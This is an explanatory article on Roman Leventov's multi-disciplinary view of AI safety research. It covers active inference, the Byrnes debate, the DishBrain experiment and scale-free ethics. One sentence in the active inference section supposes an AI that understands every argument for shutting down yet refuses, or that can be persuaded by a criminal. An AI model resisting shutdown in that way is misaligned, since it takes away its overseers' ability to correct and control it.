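# Roman Leventov's Multi-Disciplinary View of AI Safety Research

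## What the 2023 post argues and how readers responded

On 8 February 2023 Roman Leventov, an independent researcher and blogger on intelligence and agency, published *A multi-disciplinary view on AI safety research* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI alignment researchers post their work. Alignment research tries to make AI act in accordance with human values and intentions, and is part of AI safety, which deals with all the ways AI systems might do serious harm. Leventov uses "AI safety" more narrowly, to mean the same thing as "AI x-risk" (existential risk, such as human extinction). He argues that researchers should study future AI through dozens of existing disciplines and apply several competing theories from each. He would rather they do this in teams than invent new theories of intelligence on their own.

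The post uses the terms "scale-free" and "substrate-independent." A scale-free theory applies in the same form to systems of any size. Feedback control is a simple example because the same kind of equation describes a cell keeping its salt concentration steady and a power grid keeping its frequency steady. A substrate-independent theory holds whatever the system is made of. For example, a given procedure for sorting a list takes the same number of comparisons whether a person or a computer chip carries it out.

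### From physics to many theories

Leventov starts from the nature of a "relatively-near-term" superintelligence, an AI so much better than people at all intellectual work that humans could no longer oversee it directly. He is very confident of four things about such a system. It will be a physical system under the known laws of physics. It will exchange messages with people and other AIs by methods people can understand, from binary protocols to language, and no faster than light. It will have to trade speed of inference, energy, memory and bandwidth against one another. And it will have a stable blueprint, comparable to a genome, that includes its network architecture, hardware, source code and core training data.

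Each belief makes a body of existing science relevant. If the system is physical, physical theories of cognition apply to it. If its parts and its neighbours communicate at finite speed, theories of distributed computing, control and collective intelligence also apply. Theories of bounded rationality, which deal with reasoning under limited resources, apply because of the trade-offs, and general theories of evolution and of how organisms develop apply because of the blueprint.

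Leventov takes a pragmatist view of science, in which people build theories to understand, predict and control things, and a theory is good so far as it serves those purposes. It follows that no discipline's account of AI is primary or most correct. Even within one discipline the competing theories are, in his words, "all wrong, but most of them are also useful". He concludes that researchers should check what all the competing theories in the most important fields predict about a proposed AI design. If the existing theories together give enough understanding, nobody needs to devise a new one for AI.

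The physical premises are hard to dispute, but they are not enough to support the argument. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth, so the parts of an AI spread across the planet would act on slightly outdated information about one another. The theory of distributed systems would therefore describe real features of its behaviour. The delay hardly matters for an AI that fits into one building. Physical limits rule out some designs, but they don't determine either system's goals, which are what alignment is about.

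The premise about communication has a similar gap, because people can understand a protocol and still be unable to read an encrypted message sent over it. Leventov mentions possible exceptions to the blueprint premise in a footnote. One is an AI whose parts carry different blueprints, as the cells of some flatworms carry different genomes. The other is a fluid intelligence like the thinking ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*. An AI whose many copies kept learning separately after release would be close to the first exception.

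The most doubtful step is the claim that a superintelligence would not differ in kind from humans. Leventov calls it a category error to expect otherwise. He reasons that humans are already general intelligences, and the physicist David Deutsch calls them universal explainers, beings who can in principle understand anything that can be explained. On this view, there is no further category beyond general intelligence, and researchers should study how to align with general intelligences, including other people. Leventov grants that the idea is "far from certain".

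It is open to at least three objections. First, a gap in speed, memory and number of copies could leave people unable to check an AI's work, even if they could eventually have understood every step. Similarly, a home computer from 1985 could run any program given enough time and memory, but it is no substitute for a data centre. Leventov's own definition of superintelligence already includes such a gap between people and AI. Second, an equal capacity to explain things does not imply similar motives. The third objection comes from the post's own footnote, which quotes the AI researcher François Chollet. Chollet (2019) distinguished generality, which covers the tasks that matter to humans, from universality, which would cover any task that anyone could practically tackle in this universe, and did not think universality a reasonable goal for AI. His advice about what to build does not show that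 universality is impossible, and "universality" is a name for the category whose existence Leventov doubts.

Leventov's practical bet does not depend on accepting Deutsch's view. Leventov thinks that people could align only with an AI of the ordinary general kind, so effort should go to that case, where it can help. Rejecting Deutsch's view does, however, weaken some parts of the proposal more than others. Control theory and the physics of computation apply to any machine, but psychology, neuroscience and moral philosophy grew out of the study of humans, so their usefulness depends on how closely an AI resembles a human.

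### The disciplines on the list

The post lists many disciplines, and Leventov calls the divisions between them "somewhat arbitrary". Most fit into six groups: mind and value, collectives, evolution and development, control and resilience, the physics of computation, and machine learning.

The family of mind and value includes cognitive science, epistemology, linguistics, neuroscience and theories of consciousness and ethics. It also includes active inference, the theory of agents that Leventov uses most, and bounded rationality, for which he cites a 2021 review by Bhui and colleagues. Bounded rationality is relevant to his question of how an AI should deliberate about an ethical choice when it has too little time or computing power to trace every consequence.

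The sciences of collectives include game theory, network theory, political science, law and memetics (the study of how ideas spread). Leventov cites work by Critch and colleagues (2022) on open-source game theory, in which the players are programs that can read one another's code before they move. People are almost never in that position, but AI systems could be. Researchers might use the theory to find out when such systems would cooperate and whether their cooperation would include people.

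The general theory of regulative development, which Fields and Levin proposed in 2022, is a good example of a theory of evolution and development. It describes how a system corrects for disturbances as it grows towards a certain form. Leventov admits that the study is "nascent". He would use theories of this family to examine whether a "tool AI", which has no goals of its own and does only what its user asks, would still be a tool after developers had improved it over many generations.

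The control and resilience family consists of control theory, dynamical systems theory, safety science and reliability engineering. Here the post relies on the control theorist John Doyle, who wrote in 2021 about the weak points of layered systems, in which a flexible lower layer can end up serving whoever captures it. For AI safety, the question is whether an AI without a will of its own is safer than one with goals, or just easier for an outsider to take over. Safety science and reliability engineering centre on humans, and Leventov thinks they have little to offer on the purely technical side of alignment, although he calls them indispensable for judging the risks of deploying an AI.

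The physics of computation covers the energy and time that computing requires, and the post cites Wolpert's 2019 work on its thermodynamics. Under Landauer's limit, the best-known result in the field, a computer at temperature *T* must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat for each bit of information it erases, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Such results affect how much computation an AI could do with a given power supply, and therefore whether it could run in a single data centre or would have to spread across many. Present chips use far more energy than the minimum, however, so ordinary engineering limits matter more in the near term.

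The most detailed part of the list covers machine learning and includes about a dozen general theories of deep learning. One is the theory of circuits by Olah and colleagues (2020), in which the units inside a neural network represent recognisable features and their connections form small circuits people can learn to read. For AI safety, the theory addresses what a trained model computes on the way to its answer.

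Leventov sees two uses for sciences that do not study AI directly, such as developmental psychology or immunology. Researchers can use them to check the general theories against evidence, and can draw analogies from them where no general theory exists yet. He thinks that PIBBSS, a research programme that brings scholars of biological and social systems into AI safety, puts too much weight on analogy and too little on directly relevant fields such as control theory and network theory. He still calls the programme's philosophy "very close" to his own.

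Others looked outside computer science before Leventov did. *Technical AGI safety research outside AI* lists 30 questions that probably need expertise from other fields. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* scores AI research areas out of ten, though its author called the scores entirely subjective. Research on the foundations of agency got 3 for helpfulness to existential safety, and work on how models cope with unfamiliar data got 1. Leventov gives no scores, but he names a handful of fields as the most important, including cognitive science, control theory and the theory of evolution. He also rates extra work on mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside neural networks) at least as highly as extra work on his own agendas. Beyond this, his list gives little help to readers choosing where to start their careers.

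### Choosing theories and organising the work

No group of researchers can apply every theory, so Leventov offers criteria for choosing among them. He considers a theory's predictive power, accuracy and maturity, and how well it connects with other theories. He also considers social factors, such as how many people outside the AI safety community work on the theory, how many more might join them, and whether adopting it would further fragment an already fragmented field. Another is whether arguments in the theory's terms would appeal to leading AI scientists, such as Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta.

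Some of these criteria are better guides to the truth than others. A theory with many outside researchers has had more people looking for its mistakes, and they have no stake in disputes within AI safety. A theory's appeal to LeCun is evidence of his views, not of its accuracy. Leventov defends this criterion on the grounds that safety research achieves nothing unless the people who build AI act on it. That is fair, but the reasoning favours whatever those people already believe. He also doesn't weight the criteria, so the post gives no way to decide between an accurate theory with few followers and a popular one that predicts less.

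When theories within a discipline compete, Leventov prefers the scale-free and substrate-independent ones "whenever possible", because an advanced AI may redesign itself, perhaps repeatedly. A theory about one kind of neural network could become useless once the AI adopted another kind, moved to different hardware, or split into a thousand cooperating parts. A theory that applies at every scale and in every material would be more likely to remain useful. But a theory that fits a cell, a person and a civilisation equally well has to leave out most of what distinguishes them, and the omitted details may be the ones that make a particular AI dangerous. The preference is also in tension with the claim that no theory is privileged, though Leventov could answer that it is a practical rule for preparing for one scenario and has no bearing on which theory is true. He does not follow the rule strictly,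 since his own list includes theories of particular network designs.

Krakovna's *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017) also argued for variety, but as a hedge. It recommended that different teams work from different assumptions, because nobody knows what advanced AI will look like and covering more possibilities makes it more likely that some team will be right. If one assumption proved correct, the teams could drop the others. Leventov wants several theories applied to the same system at the same time, and he would keep them even if each had proved sound, because each picks out something that the others miss.

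Leventov's model for the work is the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico where experts from different fields discuss shared problems, and he wishes LessWrong were more like an online version of it. He estimates that for most disciplines on his list, between zero and nine active AI safety researchers deeply understand the latest theories. He proposes that universities run AI safety groups across departments instead of housing them in computer science alone. He also proposes that LessWrong add topic tags for the missing disciplines (it had none for control theory) and let users register their expertise on the tag pages, so that authors could find specialists to review their drafts.

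In proposing this division of labour, Leventov disagrees with John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whose study guide covers many of the same subjects. Wentworth advises newcomers to choose "breadth over depth" and learn many subjects at a shallow level. Leventov thinks that shallow knowledge is not enough and that nobody can keep up with more than a handful of fields. He estimates that learning one field properly takes two or three years, so thirty would take 60 to 90 years, and the knowledge gained first would be out of date long before the end. The arithmetic is correct, but it does not refute Wentworth, because specialists who know nothing of one another's subjects cannot tell when a colleague's theory bears on their own problem. A team of the Santa Fe kind therefore needs some of the breadth that Wentworth recommends.

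### Reception

The post received a small but friendly response. It has about 46 points on LessWrong, compared with 366 for another post from the same day. Its score is still higher than those of the twenty most recent posts on Leventov's profile, which range from 3 to 35 points. On the Alignment Forum, a more selective sister site, it is the first of two posts in the sequence *A multi-disciplinary view on AI safety* and has 16 points and no comments.

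LessWrong readers left four comments, two of them little more than links. One reader liked the peer-reviewed sources and the search terms, and thought the suggested projects drew on established fields without diluting the original concerns of AI safety. The same reader had "nearly bounced off" because of the length and asked for a version about a fifth as long. Another called the post excellent and welcomed its attention to value in a world of many agents, which matched their own thesis. No commenter discussed the claim about universal explainers or the criteria for choosing theories.

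In April 2023, Leventov published *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*, which led to a livelier exchange. SERI MATS trained newcomers to alignment research. *SERI MATS Program*, the announcement for its winter 2022 cohort, lists seminars, workshops and a research project with a mentor. Leventov complained that the seminars barely touched on the philosophy of science. He thought independent researchers needed it more than most scientists do, because their field has no settled methods and they can seldom run the experiments that AI companies can. He pointed to his February post for his own views on method and suggested that the programme work with the Santa Fe Institute.

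One reader, in a comment marked as hasty, called the letter "just wrong" in several ways. The reader argued that engineering teaches people to think concretely about complex systems and that software experiments expose mistakes quickly. The reader also thought it ridiculous to suppose that AI companies would ignore a real solution to alignment. Leventov replied that he had meant only machine-learning engineering, and corrected the text. He maintained that the companies did not plan to solve alignment once and for all before building their first general AI, because they expected that AI to help with the research.

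Ryan Kidd, who helped to run the programme, replied at greater length that it already held workshops on research strategy and supported its scholars individually. Kidd wanted them to combine broad interdisciplinary knowledge with technical depth and careful thinking about evidence. Leventov conceded that the programme seemed to be doing most of what he had asked for, though outsiders could not see it. They disagreed about his suggestion to invite philosophers of mind such as Thomas Metzinger and Andy Clark. Kidd worried that this would encourage people to imagine AI as human, and thought a language model's cognition was probably closer to that of an "alien god". Kidd was challenging the post's most doubtful premise. If Kidd is right, human psychology and moral philosophy will mislead researchers about AI more often than Leventov expects. Leventov answered that alignment requires understanding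 people as well as machines, and that Clark's philosophy depends less than most on what a mind is made of.

The two also disagreed about how many approaches the field needs. Leventov thought the best number of conceptual approaches to alignment was five to seven, or even fewer, while Kidd thought the field might need radically new ones. In a later comment on independent research, Leventov cited this discussion and again doubted the value of more "bets", meaning idiosyncratic frameworks. He therefore wants researchers to use many existing theories but develop few new ones.

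Later writers have made little use of the post. LessWrong lists six subsequent posts that link to it, three of them by Leventov himself. The most recent of the others is *What lawyers can do for AI safety* (2026), in which Radzaj, a barrister, sets out ways for the legal profession to help, from drafting standards to designing systems for gathering evidence. Radzaj links to Leventov's post but does not name him or discuss his argument. The only connection is a sentence saying that safety research "calls for a multi-disciplinary effort". Their reasons for involving lawyers also differ. Radzaj wants to recruit them mainly because he sees political will as a bigger bottleneck than research at present, while Leventov listed legal theory partly because the law might be ready for one kind of AI but slow to accommodate another. Lawyers have meanwhile entered the technical field independently. Radzaj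 points to a new area called legal alignment, the study of how legal rules, principles and methods can help with alignment problems, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues that the prevailing approaches to alignment have fundamental limitations.

In late 2025, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* still described an insular community that trains, funds and publishes its own people, largely outside universities, so research gathers in a few clusters. Some of its evidence directly supports Leventov, such as complaints from natural language processing researchers that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability kept reinventing existing methods. But the article blames shared funders, close friendships and the lack of outside review as much as narrow reading. Leventov's proposal does not address those other causes, since a control theorist who joined the same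 circle would not change them. Interest from outside has still grown. Applications to MATS, as the training programme is now called, rose about twentyfold in three years, and an interpretability researcher at Harvard called safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments.

The way the field defines itself may also keep people out. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, warned that tying AI safety to existential risk could exclude researchers who care about safety but approach it from other angles. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) found no consensus on what makes a topic part of the field. Leventov invites people from many disciplines, but he equates safety with existential risk. A reliability engineer who worries about faulty medical software has expertise he asks for, but would have to adopt his focus on existential risk to use it.

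## Active inference as a general theory of agents

Because Leventov prefers theories that hold at every scale, he turns most often to active inference. It grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which lets scientists describe any system that persists as reducing its surprise at what it senses. Brette's *What is computational neuroscience?* presents the principle as a theory of the brain, in which the brain has a probabilistic model of its sensory inputs and improves the fit by changing either the model (learning) or the inputs (action). For example, a person who expects a warm room and feels cold can conclude that the heating is off, or can switch it on.

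These descriptions are less literal than they sound. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston points out that the founding papers repeatedly use phrases like "as if" and "appears to". A bacterium fits such a description if it behaves as though it calculates probabilities, whether or not it does.

### Boundaries, surprise and free energy

The description starts with a boundary between the system and its surroundings, called a Markov blanket. The blanket consists of sensory states, through which the surroundings affect the system, and active states, through which the system affects its surroundings. In a cell, these might be the receptors and the molecular pumps in the membrane. Anyone who knew the exact state of the blanket would learn nothing more about the outside by also looking inside:

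p(internal, external | blanket) = p(internal | blanket) × p(external | blanket)

The condition does not mention size or material, so a robot or a company could meet it as well as a cell.

The surprise of an observation *o* is −ln *p*(*o*), where *p*(*o*) is the probability that the system's model gives to it. An observation with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6. To calculate *p*(*o*) exactly, the system would have to consider every hidden state of the world that could have produced the observation, and there are usually far too many. It can instead work with variational free energy, which depends on beliefs that it can keep simple:

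F = Σₛ q(s) ln( q(s) / p(o, s) )

Here *s* is a hidden state of the world, *q*(*s*) is the system's current belief about that state, and *p*(*o*, *s*) is the probability that its model gives to the state and the observation together. The sum runs over the possible states. The same quantity can take another form:

F = D( q(s) ‖ p(s | o) ) − ln p(o)

The term *p*(*s* | *o*) is the belief that perfect reasoning would reach after the observation. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, so the free energy is never lower than the surprise.

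Suppose a room is equally likely to be warm or cold, and a thermometer is right 80% of the time. It reads "warm", which has a surprise of 0.69 nats. If the agent ignores the reading and keeps its 50–50 belief, its free energy is 0.92 nats. If it updates to the correct belief, 80% warm, its free energy falls to 0.69 nats, and perception can't lower it further. To reduce the surprise itself, the agent has to act and change what it observes next.

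### Choosing between plans

Future observations have not arrived yet, so an agent needs a different score for its plans. Active inference uses expected free energy:

G(π) = Σₒ q(o | π) ln( q(o | π) / C(o) ) + Σₛ q(s | π) H(s)

H(s) = −Σₒ p(o | s) ln p(o | s)

π is a plan. If the agent follows it, the agent expects observation *o* with probability *q*(*o* | π) and state *s* with probability *q*(*s* | π). *C*(*o*) is the probability with which the agent prefers to observe *o*, and *p*(*o* | *s*) is the probability that state *s* produces *o*. *H*(*s*) is the unpredictability of the observation when the state is known. The first sum in *G*, called risk, is the distance between what the agent expects to see and what it prefers to see. The second is called ambiguity. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest *G*.

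For example, an agent might prefer to observe "warm" with probability 0.9 and "cold" with probability 0.1. Its sensor is exact, so there is no ambiguity. Plan A gives "warm" 80% of the time, so its risk is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.04 nats. Plan B gives "warm" half the time and has a risk of about 0.51 nats, so the agent chooses A.

Now suppose that plan A leads to a single known state, which the agent observes through a noisy sensor that reads "warm" 80% of the time. The risk is still 0.04, but the noise adds an ambiguity of about 0.50, for a total of 0.54. Plan B, which keeps the exact sensor, has a lower total of 0.51, so the agent chooses it even though "warm" is less likely.

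### Goals, rewards and degrees of agency

In this theory a goal is the distribution *C*, a set of probabilities over future observations that the agent tries to match, rather than a quantity it tries to maximize. In the example, a plan certain to give "warm" would score about 0.11, worse than the plan that gives it 80% of the time, because 80–20 is closer than 100–0 to the preferred 90–10. To describe someone who just wants to be warm, a modeller has to set the preferred probability of "warm" very close to 1.

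Leventov explained why he values this definition in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (March 2023). The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes had attacked the whole approach in *Why I'm not into the free energy principle* (2023). In reinforcement learning, the main rival account of agents, an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Leventov argues that the agent's goal is its beliefs about the future, not the reward, which is an influence that shapes those beliefs. He adds that reward is not useful as a basic concept for language models, which he also counts as agents.

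He also considers active inference more general than maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which an agent seeks reward while keeping its behaviour varied. Citing Barp and colleagues (2022), he argues that active inference reduces to this kind of learning when the agent's internal dynamics follow their most likely path exactly and its observations contain no random noise. He says that active inference cannot be derived from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. The first version of the example meets the condition on noise because its sensor is exact.

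Jeff Beck, who defended the free energy principle in the comments on Byrnes's post, claimed less. He wrote that the two kinds of agent are about equally expressive and can be translated into each other with a suitable reward function and method of inference. In his view, the advantage of the free energy approach is that it can infer both beliefs and rewards from observed behaviour. If Beck is right, Leventov's case has to rest on convenience. Leventov does give two such reasons: beliefs about the future are easier for people to interpret than learned rewards, and active inference agents can combine into larger ones.

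Active inference covers so many kinds of system that it needs a way to distinguish a thermostat from a person. The biologist Michael Levin's work helps here because it treats agency as a matter of degree, to be determined by experiment. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), Levin places systems on a scale of "persuadability", according to which ways of changing their behaviour work. A mechanical clock has to be rebuilt, a thermostat needs only a new setting, a dog can learn from rewards, and a person may respond to reasons. Levin also compares agents by how far their goals reach in space and time.

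Leventov treats persuadability as another name for corrigibility, an AI's readiness to accept correction, but the two can differ. An AI that responds to reasons may be persuaded by a criminal as well as by its developer, and one that understands every argument for shutting down may still refuse.

### Byrnes's objections and Leventov's replies

Byrnes accepted that the cortex predicts its sensory inputs and learns from its errors, but he objected to the free energy principle as a grand theory of the whole brain. He called it an unfalsifiable tautology, a description Friston accepts. Noether's theorem, which links symmetries in physics to conservation laws, is a tautology in the same sense, but physicists keep needing it, whereas every claim Byrnes had seen about the brain's algorithms was easier to discuss without the free energy principle. Leventov agreed that the principle is a mathematical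 tool and needs no evidence. Under it, even a rock "learns", since its temperature is an inference about the temperature outside. But he maintained that active inference makes claims that could be false, and he offered an experiment with cultured neurons as a case that was hard to understand without it.

Byrnes also argues that a principle true of both bacteria and people is a poor starting point for explaining curiosity or the striatum. Leventov replied that generality is the whole value of the framework, since nobody knows what design the first general AI will have. But a general theory still has to rule something out, as the conservation of energy, which applies to everything, rules out perpetual motion. Byrnes imagines a simple organism that survives in a perfectly uniform environment without learning anything about it. The free energy principle would apply to this organism too, so the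 principle cannot imply that organisms learn.

Byrnes used the thermostat to argue that active inference complicates things needlessly. In active inference terms, a thermostat "predicts" a steady temperature and the heater makes the prediction come true. Byrnes asked what would happen if the spring were sticky, or if two thermostats had to agree before the heater came on, which anyone who thinks of the device as a feedback controller can answer quickly. Leventov replied that control theory becomes incomplete for systems that people train instead of designing, such as neural networks. When Byrnes pressed him about an actual thermostat, Leventov agreed that the active inference description was unhelpful. He said it was still not incorrect, because active inference is a mathematical generalisation of feedback control.

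Byrnes makes the same argument about a lizard whose brain regulates its temperature by reinforcement learning. Leventov objected that this algorithm was no better justified than active inference as a description of a lizard. Byrnes pointed out that he was stipulating how the brain worked, which Leventov had missed. Leventov then granted that the mechanical description was more precise, but still thought the broader view supplied useful concepts. In June 2026, Byrnes rewrote the example so that the lizard explicitly runs a standard algorithm step by step, and credited their discussion.

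The most productive objection is Byrnes's complaint that the literature uses the word "prediction" too loosely. A weather computer produces a signal now that is meant to match a later one, and a thermostat does not, but the literature blurs the two. Leventov answered that Byrnes had not defined his terms and had ignored a large philosophical literature on representation, which Leventov admitted he barely understood. He then raised a related problem. In the free energy principle, a system's internal states encode beliefs about the present only. Active inference also assumes that the agent has beliefs about the future and that it acts to minimise expected free energy with respect to them. Leventov found the step from one to the other in Friston's work unconvincing, and concluded that active inference is a theory of agency "merely inspired by" the free energy principle and not derived from it.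 He thought that *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022) might have closed the gap, but he was not sure.

This concession matters more than any of Leventov's rebuttals, because it means that active inference doesn't have the mathematical authority of the free energy principle. Active inference's two assumptions have to be justified by how well they predict behaviour, just as the assumptions of reinforcement learning do. Leventov accepts this, and considers them no more arbitrary than the assumptions of rival theories.

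Byrnes also complains that some writers confuse learning within a lifetime with evolution. Leventov replied only that good work on evolution under the free energy principle had begun to appear in 2022. They disagreed more sharply about whether perception and action belong in one algorithm. Byrnes argues that when a prediction fails, the senses supply the right answer, but they don't show which action would have been better, so the brain must learn perception and action in different ways. Leventov accepted that the mechanisms are usually separate, but also wanted a theory of the combined system, since perception exists to guide action. Both descriptions can be correct, but an engineer would need Byrnes's to find a fault.

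In December 2024 Byrnes added that people can want things they do not expect and expect things they do not want. Leventov's reply predates this objection, but the formula for expected free energy provides an answer because it separates expectations from preferences. The agent in the example expects "warm" with probability 0.8 and prefers it with probability 0.9. The objection does count against Leventov's claim that goals are "just beliefs about the future". He uses "belief" as a technical word for any probability distribution, but in ordinary English, believing that the future will be as one wants is wishful thinking.

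### Neurons that played Pong

The experiment Leventov offered Byrnes is known as DishBrain. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*, grew between 800,000 and a million mouse or human cortical cells on a chip covered in electrodes and connected them to a simplified game of Pong. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position relative to the paddle, with faster pulses when the ball was closer. Activity in some regions of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in others moved it down.

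The feedback tested active inference. After a hit, all eight electrodes gave the same brief, predictable pulse. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of stimulation at random places and times. If neurons act to avoid surprise, they should learn to hit the ball.

The researchers compared the first five minutes of each 20-minute session with the remaining fifteen, across 399 sessions. Their controls were chips without cells, cultures that moved the paddle but received no information, and a simulation driven by random noise. Only the cultures that played with full information improved, and by the end they had longer rallies than every control group. The human cells started out worse than the empty chips, so part of their improvement was recovery from a bad start.

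In a second experiment of 486 sessions, Kagan and colleagues replaced the feedback with silence, or let the ball keep bouncing after a miss. Only the cultures with the original feedback improved significantly over time. This is good evidence that the feedback mattered, but weaker evidence that its unpredictability was the reason. The random pulses had twice the voltage of the predictable ones and a much lower frequency, and Byrnes suspected that any difference came from the waveform. The researchers also used the disorder of the cells' firing as a stand-in for surprise. It rose after random stimulation, as they had predicted, but it rose even more after silence, although the cultures learned less with silence. The researchers called their results supportive but not conclusive.

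The improvement was also small. *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?*, an article on the blog Cognitive Wonderland, estimates from the published charts that average rallies rose from 0.7–0.9 hits to 1.0–1.1. The cultures still missed the first ball about half the time. If every ball were equally hard to hit, an increase from 0.89 to 1.04 hits per rally would mean hitting 51% of balls instead of 47%, or about four more in every hundred. The article accepts that the cells learned something, but attributes it to ordinary changes in the connections between neurons. In this account, regular stimulation strengthens whatever pattern of activity produced it, while random stimulation gives the cells nothing stable to strengthen.

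Published criticism focused on the language. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), a letter with 30 signatories, described a widespread negative reaction among scientists. Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that "sentience" was a technical term, which the original paper had defined as being responsive to sensory impressions. They acknowledged leaving out some earlier work.

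Researchers have since studied different questions. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) found that the cultures beat three deep reinforcement learning algorithms when each algorithm had only 70 practice rallies, about as many as a culture plays in one session. Most of the team works at the company behind DishBrain. The result suggests that neurons learn from little data, but not that they do so by minimising free energy. A researcher commenting on the Cognitive Wonderland article recommended work by Robbins and colleagues (2026), who taught clusters of cortical cells to balance a pole. They separated training from testing so that the training pulses could not drive the performance directly.

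On LessWrong, the experiment hurt Leventov's case more than it helped. One reader studied the charts, thought the cells had barely learned, and asked what the paper really showed. Leventov admitted that he had read the abstract, only skimmed the rest, and trusted the results. The reader then suggested that the study might be a hoax and lost interest in the rest of his argument. Byrnes also believed that the authors had selected flattering results, though he offered no reanalysis and agreed that the critical letter he had cited was about wording. He added that even a clear success would not change his mind, because loose neurons in a dish can't reveal the brain's algorithms, just as a heap of car parts can't show how an engine works.

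The best reason not to rely on DishBrain is that it cannot favour active inference over a form of reinforcement learning without an external reward. Leventov himself told sceptical readers that both would describe the cultures equally well, since the two theories are indistinguishable at this scale.

### Contextuality

Leventov thinks active inference has a worse problem than any Byrnes raised. The theory gives an agent a single model of the world, in which all the agent's beliefs belong to one probability distribution. Real agents may have beliefs from different contexts that cannot be combined this way. Leventov calls this condition intrinsic contextuality and compares it to cognitive dissonance.

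A standard puzzle shows how this can happen. Someone is asked three yes-or-no questions, two at a time, and always gives different answers to the two. Each pair of answers is consistent by itself, but no single distribution over all three answers can produce this pattern, because at least two of three yes-or-no answers must be the same. A modeller could treat a question as a different one in each pair, but then the model would no longer contain one belief per question.

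Leventov traces the problem to limited memory, time and energy. An agent with unlimited computing power could keep all its beliefs consistent, but no physical agent has such power. He concludes that the ultimate theory of decisions should use the mathematics of quantum probability, which does not require a single joint distribution. This does not mean that brains are quantum computers. By 2023 researchers had begun to extend the free energy principle in this direction, but they had not produced a quantum version of active inference.

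Leventov therefore calls active inference "doomed" as a general theory of agency, but only in the sense that Newtonian mechanics is, since both are false in general and still useful. The comparison is generous to active inference, because Newton's laws gave accurate predictions for two centuries before relativity replaced them, and engineers know the speeds at which they start to fail. When Byrnes asked about active inference's weaknesses, Leventov named some, including decisions under cognitive dissonance, memory and some kinds of distributed control, but he offered no way to predict how large the errors would be.

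### Several goals in one agent

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, sees a similar gap in how active inference handles goals. His *Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency* (March 2025) compares active inference with expected utility theory. Ngo shares Leventov's ambition for one theory of agents at every scale, and he values that active inference treats beliefs and goals together, while expected utility theory separates them. But he thinks active inference lacks an account of strategic interaction between goals.

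The agent in the worked example has one preferred distribution, and the theory does not explain how the agent would settle on one if its parts disagreed. Suppose one part wants "warm" to have probability 0.9, another wants 0.3, and the agent takes the average, 0.6. The first part could raise the average to 0.65 by claiming to want a probability of 1. Committee members exaggerate for the same reason, and a theory meant to cover both people and companies has to account for such exaggeration.

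Ngo proposes thinking of an agent as a coalition of smaller agents, with bargaining rules that give each one a reason to cooperate honestly. His proposal is a direction for research and, unlike active inference, does not yet have a mathematical formulation. But it brings in game theory and the study of institutions, both already on Leventov's list of disciplines.

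## Human values, several theories at once, and an ethics for every scale

Active inference takes an agent's preferences as given, but Leventov's account of human values is about where people's preferences come from. In *A multi-disciplinary view on AI safety research*, he suggests that values are learned rules of thumb that people use to form and revise their preferences in a particular setting, such as a family, a profession or a society. For example, "never contradict a colleague in front of a client" works well in some offices, but someone who moves to a laboratory where colleagues all criticise each other may have to unlearn it.

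Leventov thinks that people have no way to check their moral intuitions as they can check their rules of thumb in most other skills. A chess player moves by instinct but can calculate a difficult position, and the result improves the instinct. In ethics, people only feel that a principled theory ought to exist, and most philosophers and religious thinkers have tried to reconstruct it from their moral intuitions.

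He argues that this method cannot produce a general theory. Because the intuitions developed among humans, they give little guidance about new kinds of beings. His examples include AIs, robots that run on living nerve tissue, and organoids, which are small lab-grown tissues that resemble parts of an organ. He makes an exception for Kant, who built his ethics on a theory of how minds work. Cognitive science has since improved on that theory, so Leventov thinks it is time to start again from first principles.

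The new cases don't show that the older theories are useless. A utilitarian would already say that if a brain organoid can suffer, its suffering counts. The utilitarian lacks a test for suffering, which is a gap in the science of consciousness. An ethical theory built from first principles also needs something to check it against. Leventov would use existing moral traditions as a source of dilemmas for the theory to resolve and intuitions for it to explain, but he does not trust them as a standard for judging its answers. If the theory is allowed to explain away any intuition that contradicts it, it is hard to see what could count against it.

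### Whose surprise counts

Leventov hopes for a theory he calls scale-free ethics, which would apply to agents of any size or kind. He starts from the free energy principle, but admits that it is "not yet an informative ethical principle". For example, a hospital and a criminal gang both keep their surprise low for as long as they last. He then lists questions that current theories of cognition cannot answer, beginning with whose surprise an agent should reduce when it is part of larger agents.

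Suppose a city asks a nurse to work nights during an epidemic. This disrupts her body's rhythms, so her neurons receive less predictable signals. Her life also becomes less predictable, but the city's becomes more predictable. If each part should look after itself, her neurons' interests come first. Leventov rejects this because it strongly contradicts moral intuition. If the largest agent always takes priority, the city may work her to death whenever doing so would make it more stable.

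Counting every agent equally does not help. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so an extra billionth of a nat of surprise in each would add up to 86 nats and outweigh any change in the nurse's own surprise. The total would also count the same disturbance several times, since the neurons are part of the nurse and the nurse is part of the city. Leventov expects the answer to need renormalisation, a family of methods physicists use to turn a detailed description of a system into a coarser one. Such methods might show how the activity of neurons adds up to the nurse's behaviour, but they would not show how much she matters compared with the city.

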